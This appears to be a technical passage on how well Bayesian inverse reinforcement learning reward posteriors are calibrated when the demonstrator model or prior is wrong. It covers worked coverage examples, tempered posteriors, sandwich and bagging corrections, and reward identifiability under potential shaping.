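# Calibration of reward posteriors when the demonstrator model or the prior is wrong

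## Reward posteriors and what calibration means

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. A driver's steering and braking, for instance, are evidence of how much she cares about speed, comfort and the distance to the next car. Most methods return a single best guess at the agent's goals. Bayesian methods return a probability distribution over possible goals, so a robot can slow down, ask a question or hand back control when the distribution is wide. This only makes sense if the distribution is wide when it should be. In statistics, calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

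### From demonstrations to a reward posterior

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) formulates inverse reinforcement learning in a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. The process has states (where the car is, how fast it is going), actions (brake, turn left) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value at a state is the average total reward it collects from that state onward, with later rewards discounted. $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Inverse reinforcement learning infers $R$ from demonstrations, a list $D$ of states and the actions a demonstrator took in them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts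 with $R$ and looks for the best policy.

The demonstrations rarely single out one answer. The early paper by Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, uses the word degeneracy for this: a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a state from which chance leads to any of three states, itself included. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the behaviour. They therefore apply Bayes' rule to the whole set of candidates:

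$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)},\qquad P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, $P(D\mid R)$ is the likelihood and $P(R\mid D)$ is the reward posterior. The likelihood comes from the demonstrator model. Here that model is Boltzmann-rational, so the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value. The likelihood also includes transition probabilities, but these are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel in the posterior.

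The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. When two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 50% at β = 0, 88% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 5. So β determines how much the analyst learns from one action. At β = 5, a single choice of the worse action is strong evidence against the reward that ranks it worse, whereas at β = 0.5 the demonstrator makes that choice 38% of the time, so it is only weak evidence.

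β has another job, which is easy to overlook: it sets the units. Doubling every reward doubles every $Q^*$, so the demonstrations constrain only the product of β and the reward. Suppose a demonstrator goes left in 8 choices out of 10. The best-fitting difference in value between left and right is 1.39 if β is 1, and 0.28 if β is 5. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same observation about a closely related model, the soft-optimal demonstrator: assuming the wrong level of randomness amounts to rescaling the reward, provided the rescaled reward is still among the candidates.

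The prior expresses what the analyst expects before seeing any behaviour, and it determines the relative probabilities of rewards that the data cannot separate. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for complete ignorance, a Gaussian or Laplace prior where most states should have negligible reward, and a Beta prior for planning problems with a few goal states. For adventure games they use a prior under which neighbouring states have correlated rewards. A prior that looks harmless can carry strong assumptions. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) demonstrates this with logistic regression, giving each coefficient the same independent standard normal prior. With two predictors the model allows a broad range of outcomes, but with fifteen, nearly all simulated data sets are almost all zeros or almost all ones. A prior set state by state on rewards may imply equally lopsided behaviour, which the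 analyst will not notice without simulating it.

The hypothesis space is the set of rewards to which the prior gives nonzero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a reward with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. If every candidate reward is a weighted sum of speed and comfort, careful driving near cyclists cannot raise the probability that the driver cares about cyclists, and her caution is attributed to speed or comfort instead.

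The Boltzmann rule is one possible likelihood, and Bayesian inference also works with others. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists several alternatives, including a demonstrator who is rational except for occasional lapses and explicit models of irrationality. The paper also explains that analysts almost never have the exact posterior, because no closed formula exists in general and the original algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward it considers. In practice, analysts either sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow, or fit a simpler distribution to it (variational inference), which is fast but sometimes very inaccurate.

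### The guarantee, and why it is an average

A 90% credible interval is a range that contains 90% of the posterior probability. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes two common ways to construct one, either by cutting 5% off each tail or by taking the shortest range that holds 90%. Coverage is the share of repeated cases in which such an interval contains the true value. A method whose 90% intervals contain the true value 60% of the time is overconfident.

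Exact Bayesian inference has correct coverage under three conditions: the true reward is a draw from the prior, the demonstrator behaves exactly as the demonstrator model prescribes, and the analyst computes the posterior without error. The proof is short. Take some quantity $r$ that depends on the reward, such as the reward in one state, and let $I(D)$ be its 90% interval given demonstrations $D$. Write $C(R)$ for the coverage when the true reward is $R$, that is, the total probability under $R$ of the data sets whose interval contains $r$. Averaging over the prior gives

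$$\int C(R)P(R)\,dR=\sum_D\int_{r\in I(D)}P(D\mid R)P(R)\,dR=\sum_D P(D)\int_{r\in I(D)}P(R\mid D)\,dR=\sum_D 0.9\,P(D)=0.9.$$

The first equality swaps the order of summing and integrating, the second is Bayes' rule, and the third is the definition of a credible interval. A particle-physics note, *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, proves the result this way and calls it the "average coverage theorem". Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximate posterior recalibration* that if nature draws the parameter and then the data, the parameter is a draw from the posterior given the data. It therefore falls in a 90% region 90% of the time, by the definition of a 90% region.

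The 90% coverage rate is an average over many different true rewards. If a company's robots serve 10,000 households whose preferences are distributed like the prior, the company can expect about 9,000 of its 90% intervals for a given reward to contain the true value. That rate need not hold for any particular household. Suppose the prior for the reward in some state is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the demonstrations amount to one measurement of that reward with normal error of standard deviation 1. The 90% interval then covers a true reward of 0 in 98% of data sets, a true reward of 2 in 63% and a true reward of 3 in 25%. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 90%, but it is lower for people with unusual preferences because the prior pulls estimates toward its mean.

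The gap can close with enough data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents Hartigan's 1966 result that, in large samples, the coverage at each fixed truth approaches the stated level, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of observations. But *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (Gustafson and Greenland, 2009) points out that such results depend on the data eventually overwhelming the prior. Demonstrations cannot overwhelm the prior on differences between rewards in the same identified set, meaning rewards that fit unlimited demonstrations equally well.

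Coverage also doesn't measure how much the analyst has learned. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) notes that a calibration test cannot catch a method that ignores the data and returns the prior. In the normal example, the prior's 90% interval has width 3.29 and the posterior's has width 2.33, yet both have 90% coverage on average. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability (for continuous rewards, the density) that a distribution gives to the true reward, penalizes both confident misses and needless vagueness. It averages 1.42 for the prior and 1.07 for the posterior.

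### Where the guarantee breaks

Writers on AI safety have worried most about a wrong demonstrator model. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. Their standard model treats her as optimal apart from random noise of unknown size. An optimal agent would do the task at once or never, so after six days of waiting the posterior assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to Alice than the effort it takes. A second model, which allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate effort, never assigns that conclusion such a high probability, even with the same observations and updating rule. In general, more data does not correct the error from a wrong model. The posterior concentrates around the pseudo-true reward, the candidate whose predictions come closest to the observed behaviour, and the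 intervals keep narrowing around it.

Calibration suffers similarly when the true reward lies outside the hypothesis space. Even if the demonstrator is perfectly Boltzmann-rational, the posterior puts all its probability on wrong candidates. Gustafson and Greenland describe the general pattern for oversimplified models: if the quantity the model estimates differs from the quantity of interest, coverage of the latter tends to zero as the sample grows.

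Inaccurate computation is the easiest of the failures to deal with. Cai and colleagues warn that approximate methods often give intervals that are too narrow. In one test they deliberately made a posterior's standard deviation three times too small, an error that would cut the coverage of a 95% interval to about 49%. They then drew true values from the prior, simulated data from them, compared the resulting intervals with the true values and estimated the correction needed. Their estimate was 3.08, close to the correct factor of 3. The method works because both the true values and the data come from the assumed model, but this also means it cannot detect other kinds of error. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues developed the modern form of the procedure in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). They limit it to "the computational aspect of our analysis"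 and add that it cannot show whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

The remaining case is a prior that does not match the population of real rewards. How much harm it does depends on whether the data identify the quantity of interest. Gustafson and Greenland first simulated a problem in which they do. With misjudged priors, the coverage of 95% intervals still stayed between 89.8% and 97.3%, and the shortfalls came from priors that were too concentrated. They then considered estimating how common a condition is from a survey of 500 people, some of whom do not reply. No data would remove the ambiguity in this problem, because completed questionnaires cannot show how non-respondents differ from respondents. The analyst can assume there is no difference or put a prior on it, which here was uniform between −2 and 2 in log-odds.

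| Actual difference of non-respondents | Coverage of 95% interval assuming no difference | Coverage of 95% interval with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −2 and 2 | 42% | 95% |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 67% | 100% |
| Uniform between −3 and 3 | 30% | 80% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 71% |

When the prior matches reality, coverage is right even though the data carry no information about the difference. The interval is about two and a half times as long as one that assumes the problem doesn't exist, but the extra width reflects real ambiguity, and shrinking it would be a mistake. When the prior is too narrow, nothing in the data corrects it. The same should hold for rewards. A poor prior does modest and temporary harm where demonstrations are informative. But where many rewards fit the behaviour equally well, the data don't change their relative probabilities, so the posterior among them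 is exactly as good as the prior.

### Calibrated about what

A reward posterior implies probabilities for the reward in each state, the demonstrator's next action, and how well a given plan would do. Some of these probabilities can be right while others are wrong.

A wrong value of β is the mildest case. If the candidates include the rescaled reward and the prior does not count against it, the posterior concentrates on rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor. Intervals for the reward values therefore miss the true values. The predicted behaviour is still correct because it depends only on the product of β and the reward. The best plan is also correct because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies.

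Steinhardt and Evans give a more worrying example, in which someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, but an assistant acting on that reward would presumably find them more boring work. High accuracy on the demonstrator's actions is therefore weak evidence about the reward, and weaker still about what happens when a machine plans with it. Measured coverage can also differ between rewards and actions. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) report in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one variational method's 90% intervals contained 52% of true rewards but 73% of the demonstrator's action probabilities.

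Regret is the quantity that matters for planning. It is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of following a stated better policy, usually the optimal one for the true reward. The posterior gives a distribution for the regret of any plan, and its intervals are calibrated if they contain the actual regret at their stated rate. The average-coverage proof applies to regret because it works for any quantity computed from the true reward and the data, even when the plan is chosen after seeing the data.

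A posterior can have correct intervals for each state's reward and still get regret wrong. A plan's value is the sum of rewards over many states, so its uncertainty depends on how the errors in those rewards are correlated. Suppose a plan passes through ten states and the posterior gives each reward the correct standard deviation of 1, but treats the ten errors as independent when they are identical. The posterior then gives the total a standard deviation of 3.2, when it should be 10. The 90% interval for the plan's value therefore has only about 40% coverage, even though every single-state interval has its stated coverage.

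Calibrated estimates of regret do not imply low regret. In the gridworld tests of Bajgar and colleagues, accurate sampling gave 90% intervals that contained 89% of the true rewards, yet the resulting policy scored 75 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. The policy fell short because the five demonstrations, each five steps long, left most of the 64 states unvisited. A calibrated posterior would predict this shortfall.

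A planner does not necessarily use the width of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean of the reward. Two posteriors with the same mean, one calibrated and one severely overconfident, therefore give the same plan and the same regret. Calibration matters once a system uses the width to decide when to be cautious, ask for another demonstration or let a person decide.

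## What a posterior converges to when the demonstrator model is wrong

A system that relies on the width of its reward posterior is in most danger when the posterior is narrow and far from the truth, which can happen when the demonstrator model is wrong. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied how posteriors behave when the model is wrong, mostly outside reward learning. Their results carry over because a reward posterior is an ordinary posterior whose parameters are rewards.

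### Why the data favour the pseudo-true reward

Suppose a demonstrator actually chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $p_0(a\mid s)$, while the demonstrator model gives $p(a\mid s,R)$ for each candidate reward $R$. If two candidates have equal prior probability, their posterior odds are the ratio of their likelihoods, and the logarithm of that ratio is a sum with one term per choice. After $n$ independent choices, the law of large numbers gives

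$$\log\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}\approx n\,[K(R_2)-K(R_1)],\qquad K(R)=\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a p_0(a\mid s)\log\frac{p_0(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s,R)}.$$

$K(R)$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how badly the candidate reward $R$ predicts the demonstrator, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. Since $n$ multiplies any gap in $K$, the odds in favour of the candidate with the smallest $K$, called the pseudo-true reward, grow exponentially with $n$. The posterior concentrates on the true reward only if that reward predicts the behaviour best under the assumed model.

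An observer who assumes too high a β can quickly become confident in the wrong reward. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses repeatedly between two options whose rewards differ by 1, and picks the better one in 15 of 20 choices, about as often as β = 1 predicts. An observer who assumes β = 5 considers two candidates, the true difference of 1 and no difference. If β were 5 and the difference 1, the demonstrator would pick the worse option only 0.7% of the time. Each of the five times the demonstrator picks the worse option, the odds against the true difference are multiplied by 75, while each choice of the better option halves them. After 20 choices, the odds are nearly 80,000 to 1 in favor of no difference.

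More than one candidate may fit best. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set that can contain several points, and that it need not converge to any one of them. This can also happen with a posterior over rewards. Suppose the demonstrator is indifferent between left and right, but the only candidates are "left is better by 1" and "right is better by 1", again with β = 5 assumed. Both fit equally badly. The log odds between them equal five times the surplus of left choices over right choices, so they follow a random walk. After 100 choices there is a 92% chance that the two counts differ, in which case the odds for one of the two wrong answers are at least 22,000 to 1. A separate sample of 100 choices by the same person could as easily favor the other answer.

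A mixture of candidates sometimes predicts better than any single one. For instance, an equal mixture of the left and right candidates predicts the indifferent demonstrator perfectly. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe an argument by Grünwald and van Ommen that in such cases the posterior may fail to concentrate on the pseudo-true value. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reworked their main example, a regression with 100 observations and 40 coefficients, and found that the prior was too influential for so small a sample. A gridworld with a separate reward for each state and a handful of short demonstrations also has little data relative to its number of parameters, so the large-sample results below are only a guide to such problems.

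### The width of the posterior and the scatter of the estimate

Let the reward depend on a few numbers $\theta$, such as weights on speed and comfort, and let $\theta^*$ be their pseudo-true values. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of one choice. Two matrices describe its behaviour at $\theta^*$, with expectations over the demonstrator's actual choices:

$$V=-\mathbb{E}_0[\nabla^2\ell(\theta^*)],\qquad D=\mathbb{E}_0[\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top].$$

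$V$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the average log-likelihood falls away from its peak. $D$ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$ varies from one choice to the next. The misspecified Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describes the posterior in large samples. Together with a classical result on the best-fitting value $\hat\theta$, it gives

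$$\text{posterior}\approx N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \tfrac1n V^{-1}\right),\qquad \hat\theta\approx N\!\left(\theta^*,\ \tfrac1n V^{-1}DV^{-1}\right).$$

Both parts come from approximating the log-likelihood by a quadratic. Near its peak, the total log-likelihood is roughly $-\tfrac n2(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V(\theta-\hat\theta)$ plus a constant. Its exponential is a normal density with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, and in large samples the prior barely changes it. The total slope is zero at $\hat\theta$, so under the quadratic approximation $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ equals $V^{-1}$ times the average slope at $\theta^*$. That average has covariance $D/n$, so $\hat\theta$ has covariance $V^{-1}DV^{-1}/n$, known as the sandwich covariance.

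The two covariances agree if the model is right, because then $V=D$, but they can differ in either direction if it is wrong. The theorem also requires a single best-fitting value away from the edge of the hypothesis space, a prior density that is positive there, and an invertible $V$. The last condition fails when some directions are unidentified, which is common with rewards.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a model that assumes normal data with variance 1 when the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The posterior for the mean is centred correctly but has the wrong width. A 95% interval covers the mean 67% of the time if the true standard deviation is 2, and practically always if it is ½. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, plotted the case where the true standard deviation is 5, using six data sets of 100 observations.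 Five of the six 95% intervals missed the true mean.

A wrong demonstrator model can also make posterior intervals too wide. Suppose a diner follows a strict rotation that takes her to her favourite restaurant for three of every four meals out. A model that treats her choices as independent allows for chance variation in how often she goes there, although any hundred consecutive meals out would include exactly 75 at that restaurant.

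### A demonstrator less reliable than the observer assumes

Now let the observer from the first example consider every possible difference in reward. The demonstrator has β = 1 and the true difference is 1, so he picks the better option with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. The observer assumes β = 5 and solves $1/(1+e^{-5d})=0.73$ for the difference $d$, which gives $d=0.2$. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the general factor by which the true difference is multiplied, which is the true coefficient divided by the assumed one.

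The curvature per choice is $5^2\times0.73\times0.27\approx4.9$. After 1,000 choices, the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{4{,}900}$, about 0.014, and the true value is about 56 standard deviations from the centre. After 10,000 choices, it is 177 standard deviations away.

The posterior's width is still correct. The choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so the observer's model fits them perfectly at a reward of 0.2, and $V=D$. The 95% intervals contain 0.2 in 95% of data sets and 1 in almost none. No test on these choices can detect the mistake, and estimating β from them requires further assumptions.

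Uniformly rescaling the reward doesn't change the ranking of plans, but it can change decisions when the reward is weighed against something on a fixed scale. For example, if fetching the better option carries a known penalty of 0.5 and the true difference in reward is 1, an assistant should fetch it, but will not if it infers a difference of 0.2.

The inferred ranking of rewards can also be wrong if the demonstrator is more careful about some choices than others. Suppose a driver values a faster route at 1 and a smoother ride at 0.5. She picks routes in a hurry, with β = 1, and brakes attentively, with β = 5. An observer who assumes β = 5 for both infers 0.2 for the route and 0.5 for the ride. After 1,000 choices of each kind, the posterior puts the ride ahead by about eleven standard deviations, and an assistant acting on it would give up a faster route for a smoother ride, even though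 she values the faster route more.

The pseudo-true reward also depends on which behaviour was recorded. Suppose a demonstrator has β = 1 on weekdays and β = 5 at weekends, and the true reward difference is 1 on both. An observer who assumes β = 5 throughout infers a difference of 0.2 from weekday data, 1 from weekend data and 0.37 from equal amounts of each. Under a correct model, changing the mix of data would affect only the precision of the estimate.

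### Steps that are not independent

In the next example, the observer has the right β but misjudges how much data she has. She records 20 trajectories of 50 steps each. The demonstrator makes one decision at the start of each trajectory, with β = 1 and a reward difference of 1 as before, and the other 49 steps repeat it. The observer multiplies the probabilities of all 1,000 steps as if they were separate choices.

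Each step, taken alone, follows the assumed model, so the pseudo-true difference is the true one. The posterior standard deviation is 0.071, which would be right for 1,000 choices. The demonstrator made only 20, so the estimate's actual standard deviation is about 0.50, larger by a factor of $\sqrt{50}\approx7.1$. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations on either side of the estimate, or 0.28 actual standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, it covers the true difference 22% of the time. An exact count over the possible outcomes of the 20 decisions gives 20%.

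The matrices give the same factor when the trajectory is treated as the unit of data. The slope of a trajectory's log-likelihood is 50 times that of a single step, so $D$ is 2,500 times larger, while $V$ is only 50 times larger. The sandwich variance is therefore 50 times the posterior variance. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, extend the theorem beyond independent observations and also conclude that credible sets can be overconfident or conservative.

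Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, but much weaker dependence also lowers coverage. If every pair of steps in a trajectory has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times the posterior variance, and coverage falls to 58%.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The simplest correction is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

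$$P_\eta(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)^{\eta}\,P(R).$$

Statisticians call the result a tempered or power posterior, and η the learning rate. In large samples the centre stays at $\hat\theta$ and the covariance becomes $V^{-1}/(\eta n)$, as if there were ηn observations instead of n. With η = 1/50, the 1,000 correlated steps count as 20 choices, which matches the information they contain, and the intervals regain their stated coverage. The prior also has more influence, because it is weighed against 20 choices instead of 1,000.

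It is easy to confuse this with lowering β, because both seem to make the demonstrator noisier. For a single choice, the two likelihoods are

$$\text{tempered: }\frac{e^{\eta\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\left(\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}\right)^{\eta}},\qquad \text{lower }\beta\text{: }\frac{e^{\eta\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

Tempering the likelihood and lowering β give the same numerator but different denominators, so a different reward fits best in each case. Tempering multiplies the whole log-likelihood by a constant, so its peak does not move. Lowering β changes the behaviour predicted for each reward, so the peak moves to a larger reward, at which the model again matches the observed frequencies.

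In the example with the wrong β, tempering with η = 1/5 leaves the inferred difference at 0.2 and raises its standard deviation from 0.014 to 0.032, so the truth is still 25 standard deviations away. Lowering β from 5 to 1 corrects both the inferred difference, which becomes 1, and its standard deviation, which becomes 0.071. For the tempered 95% interval to reach the truth, η would have to be about 1/800. The 1,000 choices would then count for little more than one, and with 10,000 choices η would have to be ten times smaller.

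### Choosing the power

The right power depends on $D$, which the analyst must estimate from the data. Wu and Martin compared four methods for choosing the power. Syring and Martin's method targets coverage directly. It draws many new data sets by resampling the original, computes a tempered 95% region from each, counts how many regions contain the estimate from the original data, and adjusts the power until 95% do. The other three choose the power to give good predictions, to gain a target amount of information from the data, or to match variances in large samples. In linear regressions where the noise depended strongly on a predictor, only Syring and Martin's method reached the stated coverage.

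With demonstrations, the method's success depends on what the analyst resamples. If she resamples single steps from the 20 trajectories, the resulting data sets vary as if the data were 1,000 independent choices, and the method leaves the power at 1. She has to resample whole trajectories instead. Bochkina lists extending bootstrap-based posteriors to data without an independence structure as an open question, so this remedy is available only when the trajectories are independent of one another.

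Repeatedly computing the posterior also takes a lot of computation, especially for rewards. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) reduces this by giving the observations random weights and reusing one set of posterior samples, drawing new samples only when the reused set becomes unreliable. The procedure calibrates average coverage over all parameters but does not ensure correct coverage for each one. Sugasawa justifies the procedure with a heuristic argument and gives no formal guarantee.

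A single power shrinks or stretches the posterior equally in every direction, so an average over parameters can hide large differences between them. Bochkina explains that a single power can generally give the correct covariance only when there is one parameter. Suppose a driver chooses her route once per trip but decides whether to brake at each of 50 steps. The route weight needs a power of 1/50 and the braking weight a power of 1. With either power, the width of one of the two intervals is wrong by a factor of about seven. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) found similarly uneven effects in simulations of a model for related counts. Powers above the calibrated value caused substantial undercoverage, and the parameter for the interaction between two counts was generally the most sensitive.

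Checking predictions of the demonstrator's behaviour may not be enough to choose the power. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, tried a version of this check on a model of how word meanings change, taking the lowest power at which the observed data did not look surprising. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that the check cannot work in a Gaussian linear model. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every power. If it is unknown, then under a standard prior the choice of power is fixed before any data arrive.

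An analyst with many demonstrations should not expect to learn from predictive accuracy how wide the reward posterior should be. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a result that, as the sample grows, the predictions of a power posterior converge to those of the single best-fitting parameter, whatever the power, as long as it stays bounded. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) notes that tempering can still improve robustness in small to moderate samples.

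### Sandwich adjustments and bagging

The target covariance is known in principle, so an analyst can also impose it directly. She estimates $V$ and $D$, then multiplies each posterior sample's deviation from the centre by a matrix $A$ that satisfies $AV^{-1}A^\top=V^{-1}DV^{-1}$. The correction can differ by direction, so the driver's route interval can widen while the braking interval stays the same. Bochkina reports Müller's result that a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting value with the sandwich covariance gives lower large-sample risk than the ordinary misspecified posterior.

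In *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023) build the sandwich width into the posterior from the start. They replace the log-likelihood with a quadratic function of its slope, weighted by the inverse of the slope's estimated variance. The method has no power to tune. They tested it on 1,000 simulated regressions whose noise varied with a predictor. Its intervals had close to 95% coverage, while the ordinary posterior's coverage fell to 69% for one coefficient. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary intervals had only about 84% coverage even when the noise model was right.

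$D$ is hard to estimate from few demonstrations. With 20 independent trajectories and roughly normal slopes, an estimated variance has a relative error of about a third. If the reward has 30 features, the estimated $D$ has rank at most 20, so the adjusted posterior has zero width in some directions, and an analyst who applied the formula mechanically would become certain of reward differences she had learned nothing about.

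Bagging doesn't require computing the matrices $V$ and $D$. Huggins and Miller resample the data many times, compute an ordinary posterior from each resampled set and average the posteriors. The variance of the averaged posterior is the average variance of the individual posteriors plus the variance of their means. If the original data have $N$ observations and each resampled set has $M=cN$, the covariance in large samples is $(V^{-1}+V^{-1}DV^{-1})/(cN)$. When the model is right, this is twice the correct covariance for $c=1$ and exact for $c=2$, but with $c=2$ it can be too small when the model is wrong.

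For the 20 trajectories, these formulas give the following coverage for 95% intervals:

| What the analyst resamples | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary posterior) | 22% |
| 1,000 single steps | 30% |
| 20 whole trajectories | 95% |
| 40 whole trajectories | 84% |

The amount of computation grows with the number of resampled sets. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, reduce it by fitting a fast variational approximation to each set. The usual approximation treats parameters as independent, but averaging over the resampled sets recovers information about their correlations. A planner needs this information to judge how uncertain a plan is.

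### What the corrections leave unchanged

All these methods bring the width of the posterior closer to the actual scatter of the estimate around the pseudo-true reward, but none moves the pseudo-true reward toward the true one. With ideal corrections, the two worked examples compare as follows.

| After 1,000 recorded choices or steps | Wrong β | Correlated steps |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in reward | 1 | 1 |
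| Pseudo-true difference | 0.2 | 1 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.014 | 0.071 |
| Actual standard deviation of the estimate | 0.014 | 0.50 |
| Power that gives the right width | 1 | 1/50 |
| Coverage of the truth by 95% intervals, uncorrected | about 0% | 22% |
| Coverage of the truth by 95% intervals, corrected | about 0% | 95% |

Huggins and Miller point out that the pseudo-true value may not be what the analyst wants. They judge methods by reproducibility instead: two valid 95% intervals from independent data sets should overlap at least 90% of the time. But reproducible answers can be wrong, as when two independent data sets from the demonstrator with β = 1 are both analysed with β = 5. The resulting intervals overlap about 99% of the time, and both exclude the true value.

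One of Wu and Martin's simulations is close to reward inference, because a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options follows a logistic regression model. They estimated how much a medical measurement must improve for a patient to have an even chance of reporting feeling better, using a logistic curve when the real curve had another shape. Under severe misspecification, all four ways of choosing the power gave poor coverage. Even under mild misspecification, coverage worsened as the sample grew, as expected when intervals shrink around the wrong value.

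Replacing the logistic model with a loss function minimized at the threshold itself, and setting the power by the method of Syring and Martin, restored 95% coverage. A similar remedy for rewards would need a loss minimized at the true reward. To write one down, the analyst would have to know how the demonstrator's choices depart from his interests, which is the knowledge she lacked when she chose the wrong demonstrator model. Without it, she can at most bound how far the pseudo-true reward may lie from the true one.

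Even correcting the posterior's width seems to be untried in this field. A literature search found no use of tempered or generalised Bayesian methods to infer rewards from demonstrations, though it did not cover sandwich adjustments or bagging. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is the closest work, but it defines a tempered posterior over the parameters of a reinforcement learner whose reward is already given.

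## Reward directions that demonstrations cannot identify

A posterior can fail to settle on one reward even when the model is correct. Suppose the demonstrator is exactly Boltzmann-rational with a known β, the true reward is among the candidates, and the analyst has unlimited demonstrations. Many rewards still predict exactly the same behaviour. These rewards form the identified set, and the prior alone determines their relative posterior probabilities.

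### Why only differences between action values matter

Let the reward $r(s,a)$ depend on both the state and the action. Under the Boltzmann rule, an action with value $Q(s,a)$ has probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Comparing two actions in the same state gives

$$\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

A demonstrator with β = 1 who picks the better of two options 73% of the time values that option 1 unit more than the other, but the two values could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The likelihood depends on the reward only through the choice probabilities, so two rewards fit equally well if their action values in each state $s$ differ by an amount $\Phi(s)$ that is the same for every action.

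An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The reward is therefore $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(s')$ the value of the next state. If all the action values in each state rise by $\Phi(s)$, then $V(s)$ rises by $\Phi(s)$ too. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour therefore satisfy

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a].$$

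This change is called potential shaping. The argument also works in reverse, so any such change leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the theorem for the soft-optimal demonstrator and traces it to economics and reward learning. Magnac and Thesmar proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the economists' name for almost the same model. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gave the version for reward learning.

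For example, suppose a commuter can walk to work along a road or along a canal path that passes a café. At β = 1 she takes the canal path 73% of the time, so that route is worth 1 more to her than the road. She may enjoy the path itself or the café. Moving the whole reward of 1 from the path to the café is potential shaping with $\Phi=1$ at the café and 0 elsewhere (ignoring discounting on a short walk), so we cannot distinguish the two explanations from any record of her walks under these conditions.

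Over a whole trajectory, the $\Phi$ terms cancel except for the one at the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the expected total reward of every plan that starts there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves conversely that if two rewards give totals that differ only by a positive factor and a constant, the rewards differ only by shaping and rescaling.

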